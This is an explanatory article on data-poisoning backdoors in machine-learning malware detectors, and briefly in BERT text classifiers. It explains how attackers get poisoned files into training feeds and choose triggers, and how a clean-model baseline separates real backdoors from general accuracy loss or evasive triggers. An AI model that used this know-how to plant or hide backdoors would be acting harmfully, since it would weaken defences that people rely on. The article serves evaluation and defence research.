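# How to tell a targeted backdoor from general accuracy loss in a poisoned malware classifier

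## What is data poisoning of a malware detector, and which two outcomes can be confused?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples, and someone else then trains the system on them. Malware detectors are a natural target because they learn from files supplied by strangers, some of whom write malware.

Such an attack can have two outcomes that look alike. The attacker may plant a backdoor, so that the detector works as before except that it passes malware containing a particular pattern, called the trigger. Or the attack may make the detector less accurate in general, so that it misses more malware with or without the trigger. In both cases, the detector misses a lot of malware in a test on samples with the trigger. A backdoor lets the attacker evade the detector repeatedly, and routine testing will probably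 not reveal it, whereas a general decline should show up on any decent test set.

### From a file to a verdict

Most detectors in this literature are static, meaning they judge a program without running it. The detector turns the file into numbers, a trained model turns those numbers into one score, and the detector labels the file malicious if the score is above some threshold. Designs differ mainly in how they turn the file into numbers.

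In a feature-based detector, people decide beforehand what to measure. For Windows programs, the usual feature list comes from *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018), which published measurements of 1.1 million files. These include header fields, imported functions, the size and randomness of each section, how often each byte value occurs, and counts of strings such as web addresses. The EMBER code turns each file's measurements into a list of 2,351 numbers. The current edition, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), uses 2,568 numbers and was released with 3.2 million newer files. EMBER is a dataset and a feature list, so any model can be trained on it. Anderson and Roth used boosted decision trees, and Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, added a four-layer neural network called EmberNN.

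*Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) is the Android counterpart. It uses about 545,000 strings that occur in apps, such as permissions, API calls (calls to functions that Android provides) and network addresses. It describes each app with a 1 for every string the app contains and a 0 for every other. The paper's own classifier is linear, meaning that it adds up a learned weight for each string present and compares the total with a threshold.

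A raw-byte network reads a file's bytes directly instead of using hand-picked features. The best known is MalConv, which Raff, Barker and colleagues trained on files from an antivirus company (*Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, 2017). MalConv maps each byte to a short learned vector, runs 128 filters over the file in windows of 500 bytes, and keeps each filter's strongest response, wherever it occurs in the file. A final layer turns those responses into a probability that the file is malware, with a usual cut-off of 0.5 (*Adversarial Malware Binaries*, 2018). The original network read only about the first two million bytes, so it could not detect malicious code after that point. Raff, Fleshman and colleagues removed the limit in *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection* (2020).

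### Where the training files come from

A detector becomes less accurate if nobody retrains it, because malware authors change their programs, often to avoid detection, and ordinary software changes too. This is called concept drift, and it can be slow. Joyce and colleagues tested a detector on files that first appeared one to twelve weeks after its training data ended, and it still separated malicious from benign files very well. It did clearly worse on malware families that had no members in the training set.

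So vendors keep retraining their detectors, which Severi and colleagues say takes tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs. Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, cite an estimate of roughly 560,000 new malware samples a day. That is too many to label by hand. The standard substitute is VirusTotal, a service that runs each uploaded file through about seventy antivirus products and stores the results. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file benign if no product flagged it on a scan at least thirty days after its first upload, and malicious if five or more unrelated products did. They discarded the rest. Anderson and Roth required more than forty detections to label a file malicious, which they acknowledge makes their dataset fairly easy.

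The weak point is that anybody can upload a file. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an ordinary user's upload can reach a training set. Antivirus engines give their verdicts on the file, and subscribers to the data feed download the file and the verdicts together. The file then ends up in somebody's training set with a label attached. The attacker needs no access to the vendor's systems and may know nothing about its model. A vendor can mix in files it has vetted itself, but screening the whole feed is expensive for the same reason that labelling it is.

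The attacker cannot write labels directly. One way around this is clean-label poisoning, in which every inserted file has a correct label. The attacker adds the trigger to harmless programs and uploads them, and the engines correctly label them benign. A detector that trains on these files may learn to treat the trigger as a sign of harmless software. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) study such attacks in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*.

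Dirty-label poisoning depends on some of the labels being false, and two recent papers describe ways to get false labels from antivirus engines without inside access. Yang and colleagues changed the few bytes that the engines' signatures depended on, and the engines labeled the malware benign. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) got harmless Android apps flagged as malware by adding a small, well-known malicious file to a folder that common feature extractors ignore. Whether that label is strictly false is debatable, since the engines did find a malicious file, but it is effectively false for a detector that never reads that folder.

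### Counting the errors

Measuring what poisoning does to a detector requires a test set of files already known to be malicious or benign. The example here uses 1,000 such files, 500 of each kind, none carrying a trigger. The figures are invented, but a good detector might produce similar ones.

| | Detector says malicious | Detector says benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 475 (true positives) | 25 (false negatives) | 500 |
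| Benign files | 5 (false positives) | 495 (true negatives) | 500 |

This is a confusion matrix. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of malicious files that the detector passes as benign (25 out of 500, or 5%). The false-positive rate is the share of benign files that it flags (5 out of 500, or 1%). Clean accuracy is the share of all these untriggered files that it classifies correctly (970 out of 1,000, or 97%). "Clean" refers to the test files, so a poisoned model has a clean accuracy too, and attackers want it to be high.

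In *Bytes to Threats*, Eljamal and Hendawi (2026) tested a newer raw-byte detector on 17,211 malicious and 13,022 benign files. It missed 245 malicious files (a 1.42% miss rate) and flagged 253 benign ones (a 1.94% false-positive rate), for an accuracy of 98.35%. A MalConv network tested on the same files missed 4.84% of the malicious ones and flagged 3.56% of the benign ones. Neither detector was poisoned. Every detector misses some malware, and the amount depends on its design.

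The miss rate also depends on the threshold, so it means little without the corresponding false-positive rate. With the threshold at a score of 0.871, Anderson and Roth's model had a false-positive rate below 0.1% and missed about 7% of malware. When they allowed a false-positive rate of up to 1%, the same model missed less than 2%. On the more varied files of EMBER2024, a comparable model misses 5.52% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Because false alarms are disruptive, operators usually fix the false-positive rate first and accept the resulting miss rate. How they recalibrate the threshold after an update can itself change the number of misses.

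### What the attacker may be after

Indiscriminate poisoning, also called an availability or denial-of-service attack, aims to make the detector worse for everyone who uses it. Lan and colleagues report that false malware labels on just 1% of the training set cut detection performance by 15% when the detector had to keep false positives low. Dolejš and colleagues trained a detector on disguised malware labeled as benign. In their most damaging test, with a poison share of 2.85%, the miss rate on ordinary held-out malware with no trigger rose from 5.3% to 14.0%. Performance stayed stable when they inserted such files with correct labels, and they attributed the damage to the false labels.

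However, the false-positive rate also fell, from 3.2% to 0.9%, and the threshold rose from about 0.60 to 0.79. The poisoned detector had become more lenient, and it is unclear how much of its ability to distinguish malware from benign files it had lost.

A second kind of attacker wants a detector to misclassify one particular program that they can't modify, such as a competitor's harmless app (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018, *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*). The poison has to change the model's decision on that program without affecting its decisions on similar programs. Suciu and colleagues call any wider harm collateral damage and measure it with a performance drop ratio, the poisoned model's performance divided by the clean model's. If accuracy fell from 97% to 96%, the ratio would be about 0.99.

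More recent attacks need very little poison for this. Across eight detectors, Yang and colleagues got an average of 92% of their chosen files misclassified, using poison equal to 0.06% of the training data for each file. The F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, dropped by at most 0.15 percentage points. They did not modify the chosen files. An attacker using this method has to know in advance exactly which file they want misclassified.

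A backdoor is more flexible because the attacker picks a trigger instead of a file. Any malware that can carry the trigger should get through, including malware not yet written. In 2020 Severi and colleagues poisoned 1% of EMBER's labelled training files (6,000 files) with a trigger of eight feature values. In their strongest attack, the boosted-tree detector then caught fewer than 3% of the triggered malware that it would otherwise have recognised. Its accuracy on files without the trigger changed by less than 0.1% on average.

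Later work has found that the effect varies much more. In October 2026 Utomo and colleagues compared several ways of choosing trigger values at the same 1% poisoning rate. They altered feature lists rather than working programs. On the 2018 edition of EMBER, the backdoor's success rate ranged from about 6% to 99%, depending on the trigger values and on which benign files carried them. Accuracy on clean files stayed between 97.6% and 98.0%, so it was practically the same whether the backdoor almost always failed or almost always worked.

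The word "targeted" can be confusing here because it has three meanings. Severi and colleagues divide poisoning into availability, targeted and backdoor attacks, and use "targeted" only for the misclassification of one chosen file. They also mention that in image recognition, a targeted attack pushes the model towards one particular wrong answer. That meaning isn't useful in malware detection, where the only wrong answer for a malicious file is "benign". In the phrase "targeted backdoor", the word means that the extra misses are confined to files with the trigger.

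In 2006, *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, by Marco Barreno and colleagues, made one of the first attempts to classify attacks on machine learning. It used three distinctions: whether the attacker influences training or only probes the finished system, whether the attack concerns particular inputs or inputs in general, and whether it lets hostile inputs through (a breach of integrity) or causes so many errors that the system becomes useless (a breach of availability). Later authors tend to combine the last two. Lan and colleagues, for example, contrast denial of service, which lowers overall accuracy, with integrity attacks, which change the verdict on specific files and preserve overall accuracy. The 2006 classification also covers a case that this two-way division leaves out, in which a detector lets through more malware in general without raising more false alarms. The lenient detector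 in the experiment by Dolejš and colleagues is an example.

### The ideal backdoor, and a figure with three explanations

Severi and colleagues also write down what a perfect backdoor would do. Let F be the clean model, trained in the same way but without the poison, and let P be the poisoned one. Each returns 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. Write x for a plain file and x+t for the same file with the trigger added. An ideal backdoor then satisfies:

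- P(x) = F(x) for every plain file, malicious or benign;
- P(x+t) = 0 for every malicious file;
- F(x+t) = 1 for every malicious file.

The first two conditions are that the poisoned model agrees with the clean model on files without the trigger and calls malware with the trigger benign. The third, which is easy to forget, is that the clean model still recognises the malware after someone adds the trigger. Otherwise, the attacker had no need to poison anything. No real detector meets these conditions for every file, so in practice researchers compare rates. Studies differ over which files the attack success rate should count, and some count only files that meet the third condition.

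Suppose a poisoned detector misses 60% of malware that carries the trigger. If we add the trigger to each of the 500 malicious files in the table, the detector labels 300 of them benign.

It may be a backdoor. If so, the detector still misses only about 25 of the 500 malware samples when they don't carry the trigger, and a clean model catches nearly all of them even when they do.

The poison may instead have made the detector less accurate overall. In that case the detector also misses about 300 of the plain files, so the trigger isn't causing the misses and the first condition isn't met.

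The trigger may also fool any detector, poisoned or clean. Changing a file changes a model's numerical inputs, and making malware look more like ordinary software can be enough to fool the model without any poisoning. Testing the poisoned detector on malware without the trigger would not expose this, because the detector would still miss only its usual 25. While preparing their poison, Dolejš and colleagues added imports and sections from harmless programs to malware, choosing the additions to get past a stand-in model of their own. With the heaviest changes, that unpoisoned model classified 65.4% of the files as benign.

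## What does an attack success rate count?

Papers on backdoors usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of triggered malware that the poisoned detector calls benign, such as the 60% in the last example. Some papers count every malicious test file, while others leave out malware that a clean model would also miss. They may check what the clean model misses before or after the attacker adds the trigger, and the choice can change the ASR a lot.

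### Three denominators

The notation is the same as for the ideal backdoor: F is the clean model, P is the poisoned one, x+t is file x with the trigger, and a verdict of 1 means malicious. If N(…) is the number of malicious test files that meet a condition, the three versions are:

- ASR-all = N(P(x+t) = 0) / N(all malicious files)
- ASR-plain = N(F(x) = 1 and P(x+t) = 0) / N(F(x) = 1)
- ASR-triggered = N(F(x+t) = 1 and P(x+t) = 0) / N(F(x+t) = 1)

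Papers tend to write "ASR" for all of them. ASR-all requires only the poisoned model. ASR-plain also requires a clean model, to find out which malware it detects without the trigger. ASR-triggered also requires running the clean model on the triggered files.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 malicious files. The clean model misses 400 of them without the trigger and 1,200 with it. The poisoned model misses 3,000 with the trigger, including 380 of the 400 and 1,150 of the 1,200.

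| | Successes | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR-all | 3,000 | 10,000 | 30.0% |
| ASR-plain | 3,000 − 380 = 2,620 | 10,000 − 400 = 9,600 | 27.3% |
| ASR-triggered | 3,000 − 1,150 = 1,850 | 10,000 − 1,200 = 8,800 | 21.0% |

Every row uses the same models, files and trigger. A reader comparing a paper that reports 30% with one that reports 21% could easily conclude that the first attack was stronger.

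Let m be the share of files that a filter removes, q the share of removed files that the poisoned model misses when the trigger is present, and r the share it misses among the remaining files, which is the filtered rate. ASR-all is the weighted average mq + (1 − m)r, so it differs from the filtered rate by m(q − r). The difference is 0.04 × (0.95 − 0.273), or 2.7 percentage points, for ASR-plain and 0.12 × (0.958 − 0.210), or 9.0 points, for ASR-triggered.

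The gap between ASR-all and ASR-plain can never be larger than m, so if a detector misses only 1% or 2% of ordinary malware, it makes little difference which of the two a paper reports. ASR-triggered can differ from them by much more, because a trigger may cause even a clean model to miss any amount of malware.

### Which one a paper means

*RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses ASR-all, since its formula divides by the whole malware test set. *Lookin' Out My Backdoor!* (D'Onghia and colleagues, 2023) also uses ASR-all and reports that 3,600 of 4,000 triggered malware files evaded a detector.

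*Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023), a paper on network traffic, states ASR-plain most clearly. It calculates the rate only on data points "previously correctly classified by a clean model". "Previously" presumably means before the attacker adds the trigger. The clean model has the same original training data and the same random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made during training), so differences between it and the poisoned model should come from the poison. On one botnet dataset, the clean neural network found only 88.7% of the malicious traffic, so ASR-all and ASR-plain could differ by as much as 11 points.

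*Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) also keeps only samples that the clean model classifies correctly, because malware that the model already labels benign doesn't need a backdoor. But the same reasoning seems to favour ASR-triggered, because malware that evades the clean model once it carries the trigger doesn't need a backdoor either.

The definition closest to ASR-triggered comes from Utomo and colleagues, who use the fraction of triggered malware samples "detected by the clean model but classified as benign by the backdoored model". Even this definition is ambiguous, because the denominator could be the triggered malware that the clean model detects, which gives 21.0% in the worked case, or all triggered malware, which gives 18.5% (1,850 out of 10,000).

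### The study that set the pattern

Much of this literature measures backdoors the way Severi and colleagues did in their 2021 USENIX Security paper. They used the first edition of EMBER, which has 600,000 labelled training files and 200,000 test files, with each set half malicious. They attacked their own network, EmberNN, and a model built with LightGBM, the boosted-tree software that Anderson and Roth had used, at its default of 100 trees.

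Both models were good detectors before the attack. LightGBM had a false-positive rate of 1.12% and missed 1.67% of malware. EmberNN had a false-positive rate of 0.67% and missed 1.11%. By the rule above, ASR-all and ASR-plain differ by less than two points for either model.

Severi and colleagues made the poison by overwriting some feature values in correctly labelled benign files with the trigger. They chose the features using SHAP, which estimates how far each feature pushes a model towards a verdict of malicious or benign. Two of their approaches matter for the measurement. In the Independent approach, they took the most influential features and gave each a value that was rare or pushed the model neither way. In the Combined approach, they chose values that push the model towards "benign" and occur together in real benign files.

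They tracked three indicators for each poisoned model:

- its accuracy on triggered malware;
- its accuracy on the ordinary test set, without triggers;
- its false-positive rate.

The attack success rate is 100% minus the accuracy on triggered malware, so 3% accuracy means 97% success. The paper somewhat confusingly defines this "accuracy" as the percentage of times the model is tricked, but its results clearly show that a lower number means a stronger attack.

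The definition covers malware that was "previously correctly recognized", with a note in brackets that the clean model's accuracy starts from 100%. The natural reading is ASR-plain, because the clean model's accuracy on plain files is 100% once the calculation leaves out the files it got wrong. With the trigger added, its accuracy would be 100% only if the trigger never fooled it, and the paper reports no figure for that. The omission is odd because the ideal backdoor that Severi and colleagues describe requires the clean model to recognise malware with the trigger on it, yet none of their three indicators measures this.

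### What they found

The table shows the share of triggered malware that the poisoned LightGBM model missed, averaged over five runs. The attack used an Independent trigger, made of common values with little influence of their own. The poisoning rate is a share of the whole training set.

| Trigger size | 0.25% poison | 0.5% poison | 1% poison | 2% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 features | 34.1% | 44.1% | 59.7% | 79.9% |
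| 8 features | 69.1% | 89.9% | 97.2% | over 99.9% |
| 16 features | 97.5% | 99.0% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

More poison and larger triggers both helped the attacker. Combined triggers were weaker when they were small. With eight features and 1% poison, the model missed 76.3% of triggered malware rather than 97.2%. With 16 features, the difference almost disappeared.

In the run with eight features and 1% poison, accuracy on ordinary files was 98.62% and the false-positive rate was 1.16%. The paper doesn't list the miss rate on plain malware, but we can calculate it from these two numbers. Half the test files are malicious, so the overall error of 1.38% is the average of the false-positive rate and the miss rate. The miss rate is therefore about 1.6%, no worse than before the attack. Since the model still catches plain malware this well, its 97.2% miss rate on triggered malware is not due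 to a general loss of accuracy.

EmberNN was harder to attack and needed larger triggers, and its response to poison was strange. These are again shares of triggered malware missed:

| Trigger | 0.5% poison | 1% poison | 2% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 16 features | 79.0% | 63.2% | 46.2% |
| Independent, 128 features | 97.6% | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Combined, 16 features | 88.3% | 88.9% | 89.4% |
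| Combined, 128 features | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.2% |

Quadrupling the amount of poison made the attack with the small Independent trigger much weaker, for reasons that aren't obvious. With the Combined triggers, the amount of poison hardly mattered. Severi and colleagues noticed that success on this network depended more on trigger size than on the amount of poison, and saw this as an advantage for the attacker, who can succeed with little poison.

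If poisoning causes the detector to classify triggered malware as benign, the attack success rate should rise with the amount of poison until the effect saturates. The rate may be flat because 0.5% poison was already enough for EmberNN, but it would also be flat if the trigger alone hid most of the malware. Telling these apart requires the same row at 0% poison, which is the clean model's miss rate on triggered malware.

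The LightGBM results are better evidence that the poison caused the misses, at least for small triggers. With four features, the share of malware missed rose from 34% to 80% as the poison increased. Unless a little poison makes a trigger less effective than none, a clean model can't have missed much more than 34% of this malware, so the poison must account for most of the 80%. With eight features, the share rose from 69% to 97%. By the same reasoning, the poison probably contributed at least 28 of those 97 percentage points and may have contributed nearly all of them. With 16 features, the share is close to 100% at every poison level, so the comparison can't show how much the poison contributed.

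### Why they also tested benign files

Severi and colleagues ran their clean models on triggered files, but only benign ones. To measure how stealthy the attack was, they compared the clean model's accuracy on these files before and after adding the trigger. If the trigger makes an unpoisoned detector call the attacker's benign programs malicious, a defender has a reason to look at them.

For LightGBM, the reported difference with Combined triggers was very small in every run. The clean EmberNN network often classified almost all benign files as malicious when they carried an Independent trigger, but its accuracy changed by only about 0.3 percentage points on average with a Combined trigger.

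A likely reason is that Independent triggers don't resemble real software. Once an Independent trigger had three or four features, no file in the training data matched it, whereas hundreds or thousands of real files matched a Combined trigger of up to 32 features. The unfamiliar combinations apparently made EmberNN more likely to classify a file as malware.

This makes Independent triggers conspicuous, but it also makes their success rates stronger evidence of a backdoor. A trigger that makes harmless programs look malicious to a clean network is unlikely to make malware look harmless to the same network, although Severi and colleagues did not test this directly, and a trigger can affect different files differently. When a poisoned EmberNN classifies 98% of malware carrying such a trigger as harmless, the poison has probably reversed the trigger's effect and created a real backdoor.

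The Combined triggers passed the test on benign files, but so would a trigger that made every file look harmless, because a benign file that looks more benign is still classified correctly. Combined triggers consist of values chosen because they push the model towards "benign", so although they look best on benign files, their success rate is the one that most needs checking on malware.

Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023) later remarked in *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* that these triggers behave like an evasion attack, which fools a detector by changing only the file. They added that the triggers work to some extent without any poisoning, but didn't say how well.

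*PBP* (2024), a study of how to remove backdoors from trained malware classifiers, rebuilt the Combined attack on EMBER with its own neural network. A clean version of that network classified up to 90% of the triggered malware as benign, compared with about 99% for the poisoned versions. The poisoned figure changed by less than one percentage point as the poisoning rate rose from 0.5% to 5%. EmberNN showed the same flat pattern.

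ASR-plain would not have revealed this. The network classified 99% of ordinary files correctly, so excluding malware that it missed in plain form would have removed very few files and left the reported rate at about 99%. Most of the malware counted in that rate would have got through even without an attack on the training data.

ASR-triggered is better, but it can also mislead. Suppose a clean model misses 900 of 1,000 triggered malware files, and the poisoned model misses those 900 and 90 more. ASR-all is 99%. ASR-triggered is 90%, because it counts only the 100 files that the clean model caught. That could still suggest a very effective backdoor, but the poisoning added only 90 misses among the 1,000 files. Anyone reporting ASR-triggered should also report the number of files in the denominator.

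A high ASR-plain for a Combined trigger on a neural network is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor. These results don't prove that the clean models of Severi and colleagues missed anything like 90%, because the network in *PBP* was different and poisoning changed LightGBM's results in a way that a high starting point can't explain.

### Whether the files could exist

A success rate can also include malware that nobody could build. In the results above, Severi and colleagues changed numbers in feature lists, and a real program may not be able to have those values. They then wrote a tool that edits Windows programs and found that it could reliably control 17 of the 2,351 features.

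The attacks were weaker under this restriction. In the runs used to test defences, with 1% poison and before any defence was applied, LightGBM missed 44% of malware with an Independent trigger of low-influence values and 17% with a Combined trigger. EmberNN missed 15% with a Combined trigger. A clean model's misses matter more when the attack success rate is this low. For example, if the clean LightGBM model already missed 10% of malware carrying the Combined trigger, poisoning would account for only 7 of the 17 percentage points.

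The results also depended on what the attacker knew. An attacker who could only send files to the LightGBM model and read its answers got about 55% of triggered malware past it, again with 1% poison. An attacker who had to design the trigger on a different model got about 45% past LightGBM and 43% past EmberNN. The weakest attacker considered also had only a fifth of the training data and used a Combined trigger, which lowered LightGBM's accuracy on triggered malware by about 11 points with 1% poison and about 40 points with 4%.

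They also checked whether the edited programs still worked. They ran 100 malware files in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a program does. Before any changes, 93 behaved maliciously. After the tool tried to add the LightGBM trigger, 47 contained it and still behaved maliciously, compared with 44 for the EmberNN trigger. Most failures happened because the program was already larger than the file size the trigger required.

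A success rate calculated from feature lists includes all 100 files, even though fewer than half are usable in an attack. None of the three denominators corrects for this. The attacker may not care much, since they can choose malware that suits the trigger or write their own, but the percentage then describes different files from the ones they would send out.

Severi and colleagues repeated the attack on detectors for two other kinds of file, using Combined triggers of 30 features. The PDF detector missed 79% of triggered malware at a poisoning rate of 1.5%, and the Android detector, a linear model trained on Drebin, missed 57% at 2%. The Android detector had missed 7.6% of plain malware before the attack, more than any of the other detectors, so its ASR-all could be between about 53% and 60%.

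Attacks have since come to need much less poison. In 2023 Tian and colleagues reduced accuracy on triggered malware to nearly zero with poison equal to 0.01% of the benign training files. They put this down to large, nearly empty regions in the feature space, where there are few ordinary files to counteract the poisoned ones. They also found that whether a trigger lies in such a region matters far more than whether its values look benign. If so, a strong backdoor doesn't have to rely on values that already fool a clean model.

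### What the strictest count leaves out

None of the three formulas includes P(x), the poisoned model's verdict on the plain file. Even ASR-triggered therefore counts malware that the poisoned model would miss without the trigger.

In one experiment, Dolejš and colleagues raised the miss rate on plain malware from 5.3% to 14.0%. If a trigger added to that malware changed neither model's verdict on any file, there would be no backdoor, but ASR-all would still be 14.0%. The clean model detects 94.7% of the malware, and the poisoned model misses at least 8.7 percentage points of that, so ASR-plain and ASR-triggered would both be at least 9.2%, even with the strictest denominator.

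The same can happen in the worked case, which doesn't specify how many plain files the poisoned model misses. Suppose the model misses 420, and only 20 of them are among the 1,850 files that ASR-triggered counts as successes. The other 1,830 then get through because of the trigger. If the model instead misses 2,900 plain files, including 1,800 of the 1,850, only 50 get through because of the trigger. ASR-triggered is 21.0% in both cases, but the share of its denominator that gets through because of the trigger is 20.8% in the first and 0.6% in the second.

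Finding those files takes all of the following verdicts:

- F(x+t) = 1, so the clean model detects the malware with the trigger on it;
- P(x) = 1, so the poisoned model detects it without the trigger;
- P(x+t) = 0, so the poisoned model misses it with the trigger.

A paper that doesn't publish verdicts for each file can still report the poisoned model's miss rate on malware without the trigger. That rate is an upper limit on the share of malware the model would miss both with and without the trigger. In the eight-feature attack on LightGBM, the poisoned model missed about 1.6% of malware without the trigger and 97.2% with it, so at most about 1.6 of those 97.2 percentage points can be files it would have missed anyway.

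## Would the triggered malware have passed a clean model anyway?

A trigger may also hide malware from an unpoisoned detector, so a tester has to run a clean model on the triggered files to check. The poisoned detector's miss rate on plain malware doesn't measure this. Most studies already train a clean model, so the test takes little extra work, but many attack papers leave the result out.

### Four miss rates

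The full comparison uses both models and two versions of every malicious test file, one plain and one with the trigger. This gives four miss rates:

| | Plain malware | Triggered malware |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | a | b |
| Poisoned model | c | d |

The rate b is the clean-model floor, the share of triggered malware that gets through without any poisoning. The trigger-specific effect is

(d − c) − (b − a)

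Here d − c is how much the trigger raises the poisoned model's miss rate, and b − a is how much it raises the clean model's. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the rise that occurs only when the poison and the trigger are both present. Statisticians call this an interaction, and economists call it a difference in differences. The formula can also be written as (d − b) − (c − a), which is how much the poison raises the miss rate on triggered malware minus how much it raises the miss rate on plain malware.

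All four rates have to be measured on the same files, so programs that can't take the trigger should be left out of the plain rates too. The editing tool of Severi and colleagues mostly failed on programs that were already too large, and a detector's accuracy may well differ between large and small programs. Filtered success rates need similar care, because counting only malware that the clean model detects in plain form sets *a* to zero.

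Here are three detectors, with invented figures, that would all appear in a paper with an attack success rate of 60%:

| | Clean, plain | Clean, triggered | Poisoned, plain | Poisoned, triggered | Trigger-specific effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 4% | 5% | 4% | 60% | 55 points |
| General damage | 4% | 5% | 58% | 60% | 1 point |
| Evasive trigger | 4% | 57% | 4% | 60% | 3 points |

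For the backdoor, the calculation is (60 − 4) − (5 − 4) = 55. The trigger barely changes the clean model's miss rate, and poisoning doesn't change the miss rate on plain malware, but the poisoned model misses more than half of the triggered files. With general damage, the poisoned model misses nearly as much malware without the trigger as with it. With the evasive trigger, the attacker could have skipped the poisoning and the miss rate would have been only three percentage points lower.

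Neither of the two simpler gaps separates all three cases. The gap between the two models on triggered malware, d − b, is 55 points for both the backdoor and general damage. The gap between triggered and plain malware on the poisoned model, d − c, is 56 points for both the backdoor and the evasive trigger.

### Subtracting the clean model's success rate

Evasive triggers have also appeared in research on text classifiers. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) examined attacks whose trigger is a way of writing. The attacker rewrites a sentence as poetry, for example, or gives it a particular grammatical structure, and the poisoned classifier is meant to put any such sentence in the attacker's chosen class. These attacks had very high success rates. Shen and colleagues trained one model on clean data and another on poisoned data,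 then gave both the same rewritten sentences. The table shows some results for BERT, a widely used language model.

| Trigger | Dataset | Clean model | Poisoned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry style | Hate speech | 88.6% | 90.0% | 1.5 points |
| Poetry style | Movie reviews | 79.5% | 93.4% | 13.9 points |
| Sentence structure | Movie reviews | 25.5% | 98.2% | 72.7 points |
| Sentence structure | Offensive language | 3.8% | 99.2% | 95.4 points |
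| Fixed inserted words | Movie reviews | 8.9% | 100% | 91.1 points |

The poetry trigger on the hate speech data and the structural trigger on the offensive language data have success rates only nine points apart on poisoned models. But nearly all of the poetry trigger's successes are evasions that would also fool a clean model, while nearly all of the structural trigger's successes depend on the backdoor.

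Shen and colleagues give two reasons for the high floors. Rewritten sentences can be unlike anything in the training data, so a clean model classifies them poorly. A test for unfamiliar text flagged 21.1% of the poetry-style movie reviews. Rewriting can also change what a sentence means, making the attacker's class the right answer. Similarly, adding a trigger to malware can break the program, and a detector that then calls it harmless may be correct.

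They propose reporting the difference between the two success rates, called the attack success rate difference, or ASRD. This is d − b, so it catches evasive triggers but can't separate a backdoor from general damage. It is also defined as an absolute value, so it would be positive even if poisoning made the trigger less effective, as poisoning did in a malware experiment described below.

### A floor measured on images

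Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, use a similar baseline for images. They study ways of auditing training labels to defend against an attack that changes only labels. The attack relabels 1,500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. The trained network then misclassifies pictures of one class as another whenever they carry a faint wave pattern.

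A network trained on correct labels also puts some of these patterned pictures in the attacker's class. Dey and Islam call the share it puts there the "clean-label floor", where "clean-label" means that the training labels were correct and doesn't refer to clean-label poisoning. The floor was 0.001 for trucks classified as deer (1 of 1,000 test pictures) and 0.061 for dogs classified as cats (61 of 1,000).

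The poisoned networks classified 99.7% of patterned trucks as deer and 94.7% of patterned dogs as cats, a gap of about five points. Subtracting the floor, which is the rate at which a clean network makes the same mistake, leaves 99.6% and 88.6%, a gap of eleven points. Dey and Islam say success rates for different pairs of classes can't be compared without the floor, because a clean network already confuses some dogs with cats but almost never confuses trucks with deer.

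They attribute the floor of about 6% to this ordinary confusion. That is plausible, but to check it they would need to report how often the clean network classifies dogs without the pattern as cats. A rate of about 6% would mean the pattern contributes nothing by itself, while a rate of 2% would mean it accounts for most of the floor.

The poisoned network's result on plain dogs matters more. In the dog-to-cat attack, 1,416 of the changed labels were on dogs and 1,499 of the changed labels said "cat", so the network learned from many ordinary dog pictures labelled as cats. Its overall accuracy fell from 92.6% to 89.3%, a loss of roughly 320 of the 10,000 test pictures. If all of those were plain dogs newly mistaken for cats, c − a would be about 32 points and the trigger-specific effect would be about 56 points rather than 89. The backdoor would still be strong, but the network would also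 have substantial general damage. Attacks that use false labels are especially likely to cause both.

### Did anyone test a clean model on the low-poison attack?

Tian and colleagues reported near-total evasion of a malware detector with 30 poisoned files, 0.01% of the benign training set. In another experiment, a single poisoned file reduced detection of triggered malware to 0%. With so little poison, the trigger alone might have caused the evasion.

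The paper's result tables include a column for zero poisoned files, which gives a clean model's results on the triggered malware. The paper compares its own trigger with versions of the Independent and Combined triggers from Severi and colleagues, using a neural network trained on EMBER. The figures below are the shares of triggered malware that the network missed when the triggers had 16 features. The poison went into benign files that, according to the model, were untypical of benign software.

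| Trigger | No poison | 30 files | 150 files | 300 files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues' own | 0% | 99.99% | 99.97% | 99.98% |
| Independent, common values | 0% | 94.1% | 98.3% | 98.8% |
| Combined | 80.8% | 78.3% | 85.3% | 91.3% |

The clean network missed none of the malware carrying the paper's own trigger, even though it misses 0.9% of plain malware. The miss rate for triggered malware probably leaves out those ordinary misses, because it counts only malware "previously correctly classified".

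Tian and colleagues don't report how often the poisoned network missed malware without the trigger, but we can bound that rate because overall accuracy never fell below 99.287%. Half the test files are malicious, so even if every error was a missed malware file, the network missed at most about 1.4% of the malware. The trigger-specific effect of the 30 files is therefore at least 98 points, which is very clear evidence of a backdoor.

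The low rate at which triggered malware passes a clean model is also consistent with the trigger's design. The trigger uses values that hardly occur in the training data, so a clean model has seen almost no benign files with those values and has had little reason to learn that they indicate harmless software.

In this table, by contrast, the clean network already missed 81% of the malware carrying the Combined trigger, and even 300 poisoned files raised that rate by only 10.6 points. The clean network missed less malware with smaller Combined triggers, 56% with four features and 74% with eight. Tian and colleagues had remarked that such triggers work to some extent without poisoning, but they gave no figures.

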